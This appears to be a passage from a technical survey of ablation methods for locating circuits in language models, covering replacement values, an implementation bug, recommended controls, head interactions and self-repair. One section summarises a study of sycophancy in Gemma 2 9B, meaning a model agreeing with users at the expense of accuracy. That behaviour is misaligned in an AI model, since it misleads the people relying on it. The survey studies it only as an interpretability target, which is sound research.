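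*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) attributes a similar argument to the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. A head that always adds 100 to the residual stream can look vital under zero ablation even though its output never depends on the input. In the paper's model, mean-ablating the first layer's heads raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, which suggests those heads carry little information about the input.

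The figure of 2.5 is correct for the total loss from deleting the head permanently. However, 2.0 of that loss would affect any sentence that calls for a name, so 0.5 is the correct figure for the head's effect on picking the right one. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes zero ablation as a clear test of necessity. It does test whether the model needs the head's output, but the model may need that output without needing any information in it.

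### Missing information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways an ablation can do harm. Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing gives them false information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by creating a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

A classifier with two possible inputs, each with its own label, illustrates the difference between deleting a component's information and spoofing it, which means replacing it with misleading information. Suppose one component tells the inputs apart. Without that component's information, the best the model can do is give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Because the component is the same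 in both cases, all of the extra loss comes from spoofing.

Optimal ablation reduces spoofing as far as a fixed value can. No replacement that doesn't depend on the prompt can give a smaller loss gap, because the expected loss of such a replacement is an average of the losses from various constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. There is no formula for the best constant, a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

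They compared the methods on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, ablating each head and MLP block in turn:

| Measure | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.907 | 1 |

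For the median component, the measured effect of ablation falls by about two thirds when the mean is replaced with a better constant, and by almost nine tenths when zero is replaced with one. Zero ablation also ranks components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so it can change which components look important.

The choice of replacement value also affects results for whole circuits. When Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits of 1,000 edges and ablated everything else, optimal ablation gave a loss gap 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resample ablation. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as Wang and colleagues' hand-built one had a loss gap only 29% lower than it, whereas under the other methods even smaller circuits had loss gaps 84–85% lower. Some circuits may therefore look incomplete only because the replacement values elsewhere in the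 model disrupt them. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise reports that zero ablation requires keeping more components to maintain performance.

Li and Janson acknowledge that the constant learned in optimal ablation may bring into use a mechanism that the model didn't previously rely on for the task. Optimal ablation is also a poor way to remove a capability, because the constant is chosen to best preserve the model's predictions. It is more useful as a strict test of necessity, because if the loss gap is large even with the best constant, the choice of replacement value can't explain the gap.

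Zero would be a neutral replacement value in a model that had learned to treat it as a missing component. Training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, can teach a model to do this. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also tends to spread each computation over many components, which would make a capability harder to remove.

### Zero ablation as a removal test

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, defend zero ablation as a deliberately aggressive test. They studied how further training changes the heads language models use for mathematics. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in Qwen2.5-Math models and in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of models that learned to reason from a larger model's outputs. They use the term "reasoning heads" for heads that appear only in the circuits of the model after further training.

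Park and colleagues want to know how benchmark scores change when a group of heads is switched off completely. They accept that mean ablation is often better in controlled settings such as IOI, where prompts share a template. But mathematical problems and their solutions vary in length, content and stage of reasoning, so a suitable average is hard to find. In a pilot on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, they mean-ablated five reasoning heads and then five heads found only in the original model's circuits. Each ablation lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. They took this as a sign that mean ablation, at least in their setup, could not distinguish the two groups well.

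The pilot is weak evidence against mean ablation, because the two groups may really have mattered about equally. A method that shows larger differences between groups isn't necessarily more accurate. The practical difficulty of finding a good average is a stronger reason to use zero ablation. Park and colleagues claim only that their results show necessity under complete removal.

In the main experiments, they zeroed about five to ten heads at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME is a harder mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The TriviaQA heads come from a circuit for answering trivia questions.

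| Distilled model | Heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Original model's | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Reasoning | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Original model's | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
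| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Zeroing the reasoning heads lowered every score in the smaller model, but some of the drops were small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 amounts to one problem. On GPQA and AMC, zeroing the original model's heads did more harm than zeroing the reasoning heads. Zeroing the TriviaQA heads had by far the largest effect, reducing every score to zero, though those heads came from a task with no mathematics. This suggests that the model could no longer produce usable answers, rather than that it had lost a specific skill.

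In the 7B model, most scores stayed level or rose. Without results for random heads, we cannot tell whether zeroing any five to ten heads would have had similar effects.

A higher score after ablation doesn't always mean that the model has become more capable. Park and colleagues zeroed a group of heads in Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, and the single-attempt score on AIME 2024 rose from 30.0 to 36.6. But when they allowed up to 64 attempts per problem, the intact model solved slightly more problems. Halving the same heads' output instead of zeroing it lowered the single-attempt score to 20.0, so stronger ablation doesn't always do more harm.

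### An error that ablates the wrong thing

A well-chosen replacement value doesn't help if the code puts it in the wrong place. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) documents this mistake in an existing implementation, where code meant to zero one attention head zeroed a slice of the attention block's output instead.

In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces a vector of 64 numbers. The attention block joins these vectors into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by a matrix called the output projection. Write z(j) for head j's vector and W(j) for the rows of the matrix that apply to it. Leaving out a constant term, the block's output is

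z(1)W(1) + z(2)W(2) + … + z(12)W(12)

Zeroing z(j) removes exactly one term of this sum. After the multiplication, the output again has 768 numbers, but each can contain contributions from all 12 heads. Zeroing the first 64 of these numbers would therefore remove a little of every head's contribution and leave most of the first head's contribution in place.

Suppose a block has two heads that produce the single numbers 3 and 1, and its projection outputs their sum and their difference, (4, 2). Setting the first head's number to zero before the projection gives (1, −1), the correct output without that head. Doing the same for the second head gives (3, 3). Zeroing the first output number after the projection gives (0, 2), which doesn't match the result of removing either head.

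Huang compared the two methods on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The prompt contains four random words followed by the first three again, and the model should output the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the correct and the mistaken effects was only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The estimates differed by an average of 0.067 nats (a unit of log-probability) per head, more than twice the average effect of a randomly chosen head. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again did not overlap.

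The mistake is easy to miss because the code runs normally and produces a plausible ranking. Huang's code therefore checks before each experiment that the ablation zeroes only the chosen head's part of the projection's input, and that switching it off restores the original output exactly. Li and Janson also replace each head's activity before the projection.

### Scores with no room to move

Accuracy can hide the effect of an ablation even when the code is correct. Huang used addition of two numbers from 1 to 20 as an unrelated task. GPT-2 small got none of the 200 sums right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. By that measure, any ablation that harmed copying would have appeared perfectly specific to it.

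On the copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time. Accuracy had plenty of room to fall, but it could miss a substantial loss of confidence. The right word's mean log-probability was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 44%. An ablation could cut that probability by a third and often still leave the right word ranked first. Huang therefore measured log-probability, which can register damage at both extremes.

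### What held up on new prompts

Huang chose the five most important heads using 100 copying prompts and measured their effects on another 100. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets of prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.974. On the new prompts, zeroing one of the five chosen heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which reduces its probability by about a third. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the effect of the chosen five.

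The evidence that these heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Zeroing them harmed addition by about 0.27 nats on average, roughly two thirds of the harm to copying. The difference between the tasks was 0.139 nats, and about 8% of the random sets matched or exceeded it. In a rerun with 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats, and about 27% of random sets matched or exceeded it. The heads in DistilGPT2 passed this test, with a difference of 0.492 nats that no random set matched.

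Huang zeroed the five heads one at a time and averaged the results, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five are missing at once, as a test of a circuit would need to. Addition is also a poor comparison task because the model can't add. The drop in log-probability on addition may reflect damage to something more basic, such as the tendency to answer a sum with a number.

### A minimum set of controls

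Given these problems, a claim that removing a circuit removes a capability needs at least five controls:

1. Matched random sets. Besides matching the circuit's size and mix of components, these should preferably come from the same layers. Ablate each set as a whole, because averaging single ablations misses interactions. If the real circuit does more harm than all of 19 random sets, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, so even a modest number of runs is informative.

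2. Held-out prompts. The components that score highest on one sample owe part of their rank to chance, so their effects need measuring on prompts that played no part in the choice. A different dataset is a stronger test. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, picked five mathematics heads using 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Zeroing them also greatly reduced performance on a separate arithmetic dataset.

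3. An unrelated task. The intact model should do well enough on it for damage to show, but not so well that accuracy hides a loss of confidence. A single task can mislead, and Bair and colleagues used four general benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and reading.

4. Loss on general text. This can reveal broad damage that a few benchmarks miss. It would have helped to show whether zeroing the TriviaQA heads in *Thinking Sparks!* had damaged the model's ability to produce text in general.

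5. A second ablation type. If zero ablation destroys the behaviour but mean ablation barely affects it, the model probably depended on the components' constant output rather than on what they computed from the prompt. Where no suitable average exists, optimal ablation can serve as the second type, since it needs only a sample of prompts and a loss to minimise.

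## Removing one component compared with removing the whole circuit

A direct comparison involves ablating each part of a circuit alone, then all the parts together, and giving the model the same test each time. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, did this for four attention heads in a small language model. Removing all four did nearly twice as much harm as the four single removals added together. Results differ for other models and tasks, and in some cases removing two heads changes the output less than removing only one of them.

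### Four heads that retrieve a code

Xu's model has 51 million parameters and 8 layers of 16 heads. Xu trained it on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories, mixed with retrieval exercises. Each exercise contains a secret code, followed by other text and then a prompt for the code. The code is one of 512 single-token words.

To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how varied each head's output is at the point where the model has to answer. The outputs on 2,000 exercises form a matrix with singular values σ(1), σ(2) and so on. If p(i) is the square of σ(i) divided by the sum of all the squares, then

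participation ratio = exp(−sum over i of p(i) log p(i))

The ratio is 1 if the head's output always points in the same direction, and higher if the output depends on the prompt. As the model learned to retrieve codes, the ratio rose from below 3 to above 21 in four first-layer heads (3, 6, 14 and 15). No other head changed nearly as much. These four attend to the code 42 to 95 times as strongly as to a typical other position.

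Xu then zeroed heads in the model after 4,000 training steps. The matched set is four other heads from the same layer.

| Heads zeroed | Retrieval accuracy | Drop | Loss on stories | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – | 1.706 | – |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 | 0.034 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 | 0.019 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 | 0.117 |
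| Matched set (0, 1, 5 and 7) | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 | 0.096 |
| All 16 in the layer | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 | 2.257 |

Ablating the heads one at a time suggests that head 15 matters and the other three hardly do. The four single drops add up to 0.366, but ablating all four heads together causes a drop of 0.692, 1.9 times as much. The difference of 0.326 is the sum of the interactions among the heads. Xu did not ablate pairs or groups of three, so we can't tell from the table which heads compensate for the loss of which others.

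The four heads are in the same layer and run in parallel, so removing one doesn't change the output of the others. The interaction must arise later in the model or from the way Xu scored the answers. Accuracy has a threshold, which can produce an interaction by itself. Suppose each head adds 1 to the right code's score and the best wrong code scores 2.5. With one head missing, the right code scores 3 and still wins, but with two missing it scores 2 and loses. No single ablation lowers accuracy, even though the heads' contributions to the score are additive. Xu reports only accuracy for this experiment, so the figure of 1.9 may partly reflect this threshold. Logit margins would help determine whether it does.

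Zeroing the circuit leaves accuracy at 0.151, and zeroing the layer's other 12 heads as well only lowers it to 0.129, so the circuit accounts for nearly all of the layer's role in retrieval. But 0.151 is far above the 0.002 expected from guessing among 512 equally common codes. Either later layers can retrieve some codes without these heads, or the model has learned which codes are more likely.

### What the four-head removal cost

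Removing the circuit raised the loss on ordinary stories by 0.117, compared with 0.006 to 0.034 for single heads. This is also more than the sum of the single-head increases, which is 0.068. Most of the increase seems typical of removing four heads from the first layer, because the matched set raised the loss by 0.096 without affecting retrieval. But a second random set from that layer raised it by only 0.048, so two sets are too few to establish what is typical. Average loss on stories also can't show whether the removal damaged some other specific ability.

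Head 6 causes half of the summed single-head side effects but only a tenth of the summed drop in retrieval. The table can't show whether removing only the other three heads would eliminate retrieval with fewer side effects, since head 6 might matter much more once the others are gone.

Xu also tested a harder version of the exercise, with more text and distracting words between the code and the question. The intact model scored 0.221. Removing the circuit reduced the score to 0.129, but removing the matched random set raised it to 0.340. Random ablation can therefore change performance substantially, sometimes for the better.

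The same four heads accounted for a larger share of the ability later in training. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396 at step 800 and from 0.995 to 0.173 at step 10,000.

Xu trained the model five more times from different random starting points, and the measure selected different heads each time. In one of these models, it selected four heads in the last two layers. Removing them lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while removing random heads from those layers had almost no effect. Yet removing first-layer heads 3, 6, 14 and 15, which the measure had not selected in this model, lowered accuracy to 0.251. Xu concludes that this model uses both sets. That seems likely, although the experiment did not test removing random first-layer heads or removing both sets together. If Xu is right, the four later heads that Xu had identified as this model's circuit were only part of it.

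### An incomplete circuit in Pythia 410M

Xu encountered the same problem in Pythia 410M, a language model with 384 heads. The task was induction, in which the model continues a repeated pattern, such as by outputting B after "A B … A". Induction heads do this by attending from the second A to the token that followed the first. Xu measured each head's selectivity by dividing its attention to the correct position by the attention that position would receive if the head spread its attention evenly.

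The test used 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Xu tried several sets of heads:

| Heads zeroed | Number | Accuracy | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.7% | – |
| Top heads by participation ratio | 6 | 2.1% | 43% |
| Induction heads found by main or second role | 3 | 0.85% | 77% |
| Selectivity of at least 100 | 8 | 0.10% | 97% |
| Selectivity of at least 50 | 11 | 0.0% | 100% |

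Ablating the three-head set did more harm than ablating the six-head set because most of the six heads had other functions. The progression from 43% to 100% therefore came first from choosing better heads and then from making the set more complete. Only three of the 11 induction-selective heads were among the 30 with the highest participation-ratio scores, so a search limited to those 30 would have missed the other eight.

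Ablating a single head in layer 11 removed about half of the model's induction accuracy. The head mainly attends to the first token (selectivity 287), but it is also selective for induction (124). Labelling each head only by its strongest pattern would therefore leave it out of the induction circuit. Despite its large effect on induction, the head is not a clean target, because ablating it also removes whatever its attention to the first token contributes.

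The intact model answered about 74 of 2,000 sequences correctly (3.7%). Removing eight heads left two correct answers and removing 11 left none, so the evidence that the last three heads matter rests on two sequences. Xu also reports no random control for this model. The results show that removing a poorly chosen set of heads can make a capability look more resistant to removal than it is, but they don't establish that the circuit has exactly 11 heads.

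### Cases where single heads are a better guide

In a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, single ablations gave a much better picture of induction. The intact model's accuracy was 16.1%. Zeroing any one of three induction heads lowered it by 5 to 10 percentage points, and zeroing any one of three previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before, lowered it by at most 1 point. Zeroing all six lowered it by 15.3 points, to 0.85%. The single drops therefore add up to at least about the size of the joint drop, and perhaps twice that. Part of the reason is that accuracy can't fall by more than 16.1 points, however many heads are zeroed.

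Larger models also differ in how many heads they need for the task. In OLMo 1B, zeroing two heads reduced induction accuracy from 1.0% to 0.05%. In Pythia 1B, zeroing three heads removed 94% of the accuracy, but reducing it to zero required zeroing 11 heads.

A capability can also have more than one set of heads whose removal disables it. Induction heads rely on earlier previous-token heads, as they do in the indirect object circuit. Removing eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B reduced induction accuracy to zero, although none of the eight was in the three-head induction circuit. The two groups form a chain, like the AND gate described earlier, so removing either one disables the task. But the controls look weak. Xu gives identical random-control scores for the previous-token and induction circuits in all three billion-parameter models, even though the circuits differ in size and are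 mostly in different layers. The random sets therefore probably don't match the previous-token circuits.

A single random set can be very unrepresentative. Xu drew nine random sets to match an 11-head circuit in Pythia 1B, where the intact model scored 4.05%. Ablating one set raised accuracy to 36.05%, and ablating another lowered it to 0.65%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation for the increase. A researcher who drew only one set could have concluded that the circuit was highly specific or barely specific, depending on the draw.

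### Pairs that add, reinforce or cancel

The interaction between heads can vary within one model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Google's Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to play one of three characters, who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They then zeroed heads and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their additivity ratio is

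effect of removing the heads together / sum of the effects of removing each alone

For the warm character, three pairs of heads had ratios from 1.43 to 1.74, and three others had ratios from 0.16 to 0.28. Larger groups gave these ratios:

| Heads zeroed | Warmth | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 6 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Top 10 | 0.96 | 1.48 | 1.27 |

Jain and colleagues interpret low ratios as a sign of redundancy, where heads can substitute for one another. This seems backwards, because redundant heads should give a ratio above 1, like max(a, b) in the earlier toy example.

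The low ratios are more consistent with effects that cancel. Zeroing head 3 in layer 22 and head 5 in layer 18 together had an effect of 0.002, while their single effects added up to 0.015. At least one head must therefore have had an effect of 0.0075 or more, so removing both changed the output less than removing that head alone. Heads that push the output in opposite directions could produce this result, but backup heads would not.

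The high ratios may not show a true interaction either. For small changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads shift the logits equally and in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence. The ratio is 2, even though the heads' contributions simply add. Unrelated shifts give a ratio of about 1, and equal but opposite shifts give about 0. The divergences for pairs were all below 0.04, so the ratios may mainly show whether the heads shift the logits in the same direction.

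These experiments also provide little evidence about removing sycophancy. Even the top ten heads together had only 1.6–4.4% of the effect of removing a full layer's output. Jain and colleagues measured how much the predictions changed but did not test whether the model became less likely to agree.

### A shortcut spread over dozens of heads

Some behaviours have no small set of responsible heads. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that reads a text and chooses among options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name instead of the one with the right description. Their fine-tuned version of Laya took this "name shortcut" in 66.9% of 320 cases.

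Khan and colleagues ablated each of the model's 448 heads by replacing its output with an average. The largest effect of any one head was 8.8 percentage points. They then ranked the heads using two kinds of question and removed increasing numbers of heads while testing on two other kinds, where the shortcut rate was 75.0% before any removal. The model reads off each option's score at a marker token in front of the option. Khan and colleagues also blocked attention from this token to the option's name, which removes one kind of connection between token positions and leaves the rest of each head working.

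| What was removed | Shortcut rate | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Top head | 70.6% | 90.3% |
| Top 10 heads | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 40 heads | 40.6% | 74.7% |
| Top 80 heads | 29.4% | 41.9% |
| 80 random heads (average of five sets) | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| Attention from marker to name, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Attention from marker to name, all 28 layers | 1.9% | 90.6% |

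Removing more heads does reduce the model's use of the shortcut, but with 80 heads removed, the model gets fewer than half of the ordinary questions right. Its shortcut rate is then close to the rate that guessing would give, which is about 27% if each question offers its full set of three or five options. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the model's failure to choose sensibly between the options.

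Blocking attention to the names in just four layers works much better. The shortcut rate falls further, and the model picks the right description 77.5% of the time, up from 23.1%. Blocking other connections in the same layers, such as those to the question or the text, had little effect on the shortcut. The relevant computation is therefore concentrated in a few layers and one kind of connection, but the heads that perform it also perform other computations, which ablating whole heads removes too.

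The edit lowers accuracy only slightly on questions with the original names, partly because an option's name and description point to the same answer, so the model can lose one and still answer correctly. But the edit also removes the model's ability to use names when it needs them. When Khan and colleagues deleted the descriptions from all 951 of their questions, blocking the names in layers 14–17 lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 61.5%, and blocking them in every layer lowered it to 12.7%.

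A mechanism can look unimportant when it is tested alone. For example, Khan and colleagues trained another version of Laya on examples with altered names, and it took the shortcut only 11.2% of the time. Blocking the names in layers 14–17 lowered the rate by just 6.5 points, but blocking the descriptions in those layers raised the rate to 55.9%. The model could still use the names, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

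### Groups of heads that only look like circuits

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested whether removing groups of heads that tend to be active together does the harm that removing a circuit should do. For each of 2,000 inputs, Xu recorded whether each head's strongest attention weight was above that head's median, then grouped heads whose records were statistically linked. Xu zeroed each chosen group and compared the result with zeroing five random sets of heads of the same size.

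Two of the models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, are dense, so they use all their parameters on every token. The third, OLMoE, is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that selects eight for each token. In ordinary text, Xu found clear groups of heads in OLMoE only after sorting the inputs by which experts the router favoured. The last row covers the inputs on which Xu then found a group.

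| Model and text | Heads zeroed | Change in loss | Average change for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, random tokens | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 |
| Pythia 1B, random tokens | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 |
| OLMo 1B, ordinary text | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 |
| Pythia 1B, ordinary text | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 |
| OLMoE, ordinary text | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 |

Removing any of the four groups in the dense models did more harm than removing a random set did on average. The clearest case is OLMo 1B on ordinary text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. Removing more heads can do less damage. On random tokens, zeroing all 16 heads in OLMo's first layer raised the loss by 1.78, slightly less than zeroing only five of them.

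In OLMoE, removing the group of heads improved the model's predictions, and the improvement was larger on inputs that weren't used to find the group. Randomly sorted inputs never produced as strong a statistical link between the heads, so the link was real, but the heads were not helping the model on this text. Xu suggests that they mostly add noise.

Xu presents this failure as a limit of this way of proposing groups, tested on one mixture-of-experts model. It doesn't show that such models lack circuits. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu had already found four heads in OLMoE whose removal reduced induction accuracy from 4.8% to zero. But removing four random heads from the same layers lowered it to 1.3%, so the circuit was not very distinctive.

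The positive results for the dense models also need some caution. With only five random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, even for a group that does more harm than all of them. For ordinary text, the random sets appear to come from the whole model, while the tested groups are all in early layers. The tested groups may therefore have done more harm partly because they are in early layers.

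Xu also uses the raw logit of the right token as the main measure, which can mislead. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a lower logit for the right token doesn't necessarily mean a worse prediction. In Pythia 1B on ordinary text, this logit fell by 3.0 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the logits of other tokens must have fallen too. Xu attributes the small rise in loss to later layers rebuilding the missing output, but a shared fall in the logits would explain it more simply. The group seems to matter, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but a logit margin would measure its effect better.

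Xu did not ablate any of these heads individually. The tests can show that a model needs a group of heads, but not whether ablating just one of them would have been enough to remove the capability.

### When one component is enough

Removing one head did not eliminate the target ability in any of these experiments. Removing the strongest head reduced the ability by about a third to two thirds, except in Laya, where the reduction was much smaller. Single ablation can still find heads that matter with little compute. It can also disable a capability when every route to the answer passes through one component, or when training has made each connection in a small circuit individually necessary.

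Single ablations were misleading in two of these experiments. They made three of the four retrieval heads look unimportant, and they did not reveal that the head whose removal halved Pythia 410M's induction accuracy also served another function. Circuit ablation overcomes redundancy only if the circuit is complete, as the backup name-movers in the indirect object task showed.

Measuring each component twice makes these cases easier to tell apart. If C is the whole circuit and a is one of its components, the two measurements are

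effect alone = loss(a)

effect last = loss(C) − loss(C without a)

Component a has two effects to compare, the harm from removing it alone and the extra harm from removing it last, after the rest of the circuit is gone. In the earlier toy example, the two effects are equal when the output is a + b. When the output is max(a, b), removing either component does 0 harm alone and 1 last, and when it is a × b, removing either does 1 alone and 0 last. Measuring both effects for every component in a circuit of n components takes 2n + 1 ablations, or nine for Xu's four heads. With so few heads, a researcher could also test all 15 combinations.

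### Comparing removals of equal size or equal effect

Ablating a four-head circuit will usually do more harm than ablating one head because it removes more of the model. Comparing the circuit with other groups of four heads, and the single head with other single heads, controls for size. The four heads with the largest individual effects are a harder baseline to beat than matched random sets, and comparing the circuit with them shows whether finding it was any better than ranking heads one by one.

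One way to compare the side effects of two removals is to divide the harm to the target capability by the harm to everything else. Matching the removals by size isn't enough. In the retrieval experiment, removing head 15 lowered accuracy by 0.13 for each 0.01 rise in story loss, while removing the whole circuit lowered it by 0.06 for the same rise. Head 15 is the better choice by this measure, but removing it leaves accuracy at 0.596, so this removal doesn't go far enough.

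A more useful comparison fixes how much of the capability must be removed, then measures the harm to the model's other abilities. Ablating 80 heads brought Laya's shortcut rate below 30% but lowered ordinary accuracy by 48 points, while blocking attention to names in four layers also brought the rate below 30% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points. To compare head 15 with its circuit in this way, a researcher could scale down the output of all four heads until accuracy reached 0.596, then check whether the story loss was above or below 1.725. The researcher would need to scale in small steps, since weaker ablation does not always do less harm.

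Researchers can instead match a random control to the circuit by its side effects, removing random heads until general performance falls as much as it does without the circuit, then testing the target task. Xu's matched set happens to come close to this. Removing it raised the story loss to 1.802, compared with 1.823 for the circuit, but retrieval accuracy was still 0.847. General damage of that size is therefore unlikely to explain the loss of retrieval when the circuit is removed.

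## How the rest of the model compensates for a removal

Self-repair can leave much of a capability in place after its circuit is ablated, as with the backup name-movers in GPT-2 small. Two papers from 2026 offer different explanations. One describes backup components that become important once the circuit fails. The other describes components that already responded to the circuit before the ablation. Many of these counteract the circuit's output, and they do so less once the circuit is gone. The difference matters for removal because ablating a backup component weakens the behaviour further, while ablating one that counteracts the circuit may strengthen it.

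### Early reports and the role of normalisation

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, trace the idea of self-repair through several earlier studies. After the discovery of backup name-movers, McGrath and colleagues (2023) found whole layers compensating for one another in Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model, and called this the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP blocks that counteract the model's top-ranked token. McDougall and colleagues showed that one head in GPT-2 small lowers the score of whichever token the model currently ranks highest. Rushing and Nanda (2024) ran the most systematic study and concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They attributed part of it to normalisation and part to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated.

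Normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size before components read it, and again before the model computes its logits. If an ablation shrinks the stream from a size of 10 to 8, for example, the rescaling makes every remaining contribution count 1.25 times as much. Heads that added 2.0 to the logit margin then add 2.5, although their output hasn't changed.

Gong and colleagues measured how much normalisation contributes to this effect in the IOI circuit by repeating their ablations with the rescaling factors fixed at their normal values. The eight backup heads still showed 81% of their increase in importance, so normalisation accounts for about a fifth of it. Ahmad and colleagues found a share of at most 4.5% in the cases they checked, but they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it. That replacement does not necessarily shrink the residual stream, and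 they say their figure does not apply to deletion.

### Name-movers and backups removed together

Gong and colleagues zeroed the name-movers and the backups separately and then together, on prompts where the intact model's average margin is 2.57.

| Heads zeroed | Sum of single drops | Joint drop | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
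| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Removing either group lowers the margin by little more than a tenth, but removing both lowers it by half. The interaction between the two groups, by the formula given earlier, is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint drop. A threshold in the scoring might explain the result for Xu's retrieval heads, but it can't explain this one, because the measure here is a margin and not accuracy. Within each group, the joint drop is slightly smaller than the sum of the single drops. Someone who tested each group only by itself would therefore see no sign that one can replace the other.

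With all 11 heads removed, the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. Removing the last stage of the circuit and its known backups weakens the behaviour but does not eliminate it.

The paper also measures how much each head's own output adds directly to the margin, leaving out any effect through later components.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact | After removing the name-movers | Change |
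|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name-movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The model loses 2.52 of direct support, but the margin falls by only 0.28. The known backups make up less than half of the difference. The other 133 heads make up slightly more than the backups do, because as a group they go from lowering the margin to raising it. A search for backups therefore covers only part of the compensation. The 133 heads include the two negative name-movers, which normally lower the right name's score, but the totals don't show how much of the change is theirs.

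### Searching with the circuit already removed

A perfect backup is invisible in an intact model. Let q be 1 when the main circuit works and 0 when it has been ablated, and let b be the backup's activity, normally 1. Suppose

output = q + (1 − q) × b

While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The backup therefore gets the same score as an irrelevant component from every method based on single ablations or gradients. Once q is 0, the output equals b, so the behaviour depends entirely on the backup.

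The method that Gong and colleagues call conditional co-ablation therefore measures every candidate twice:

1. Choose the primary set, meaning the components already believed to cause the behaviour. For IOI, these are the three name-movers, and the other 141 heads are the candidates.
2. Run the intact model on a sample of prompts (96 in the main experiment) and save its logits at the position where it must answer.
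3. Zero each candidate by itself and measure how far the logits move.
4. Restore the candidates, zero the whole primary set, and save the new logits as a second reference.
5. With the primary set still zeroed, zero each candidate in turn and measure how far the logits move from the second reference.
6. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 5, and rank the candidates by this difference, called growth.

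The size of a movement is

size = sum over all tokens t of p(t) × (v(t) − v̄)²

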